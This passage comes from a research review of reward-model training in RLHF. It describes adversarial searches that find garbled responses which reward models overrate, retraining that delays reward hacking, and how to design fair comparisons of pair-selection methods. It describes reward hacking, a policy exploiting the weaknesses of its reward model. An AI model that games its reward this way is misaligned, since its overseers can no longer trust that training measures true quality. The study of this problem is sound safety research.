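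More than 80% of these attacks succeeded against three leading reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters. Some of the overrated responses had no punctuation, and some had random text in the middle. Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 such responses with ordinary ones, marked the ordinary ones as preferred and retrained the reward model. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks. Policies could then train for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

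This is good evidence that a small number of targeted pairs can delay over-optimization. But the threefold figure comes from a comparison with conventional reward models, so it doesn't show what 1,000 random pairs from the current policy would have achieved. Bukharin and colleagues also assumed that the ordinary response in each pair was better, instead of having people label the pairs. That is reasonable when the other response is garbled text, but riskier when it is a persuasive wrong answer.

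They also found a possible reason why disagreement so often fails to beat random selection. Disagreement between two reward models was a good sign of low quality only after an optimizer had looked for weaknesses. The correlation between the models' disagreement about a response and its score from a gold model was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for responses from the adversarial search.

### A fair test

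A fair test would give every method the same pool of fresh responses from the current policy. The baseline would choose pairs at random. The other methods could include ensemble variance, a criterion based on the loss from a wrong decision, and D-optimal selection, which did best in Shen and colleagues' comparison. If the researchers add responses from an adversarial search, they should also run random selection on the enlarged pool. Otherwise they could mistake a benefit of the new responses for a benefit of the selection criterion.

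Each method should get the same amount of human labeling time. If random pairs take one minute each and selected pairs take 90 seconds, 100 hours would yield 6,000 random comparisons or 4,000 selected ones. Researchers should also give every method the same number of tuning runs, including random selection, which should have any settings it shares with the other methods tuned too. They should choose settings on data that they don't use for the final scores.

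The judge that evaluates the policies should be separate from the labelers and the reward models. Afrin and Shihab used a judge from a model family excluded from all their ensembles. A separate judge still makes errors, so they recommend using two measures of quality that work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a model judge. Researchers can calculate the reward models' errors against each measure and take the covariance between the two sets of results. Noise in the measures then cancels out if it is independent.

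The judge also has to be good at comparing responses to the same prompt. Afrin and Shihab cite an audit of 5,000 prompts in which a judge's overall correlation with the labels greatly overstated its ability to pick the best of four responses, because much of the correlation came from differences between prompts.

To test for over-optimization, researchers should measure true quality at several strengths of optimization. They could start with the best of 4, 64 and 1,024 responses, which give divergences of about 0.6, 3.2 and 5.9 nats. They could then use reinforcement learning with progressively weaker penalties until quality declines for every method. The main results would be the highest quality each method reaches and how far the policy can move before quality declines.

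The number of runs depends on how much they vary. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

16(s/δ)²

runs, where s is the standard deviation between runs. With the variation that Melikidze and colleagues found in their reward models, detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 25 runs of DRTS or 5 of DeltaUCB. Each run has to repeat the whole process, from choosing queries to training the policy. Researchers should count collapses separately instead of only averaging them with the other runs. Telling a collapse rate of one in three from one in twenty takes about 30 runs per method.

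A fair test should include the costs of both computation and labeling. Melikidze and colleagues spent about 600 GPU-hours generating 30 responses for each of 60,000 prompts. Random selection needs only two responses per prompt, which would take about 40 GPU-hours for all 60,000. Active selection on 10,000 prompts would take about 105 GPU-hours, including the time to choose pairs. It would therefore use about 65 more GPU-hours but save 50,000 comparisons, which would take people over 800 hours at a minute each. Active selection is then cheaper unless a GPU-hour costs more than about 13 times as much as an hour of a labeler's time.
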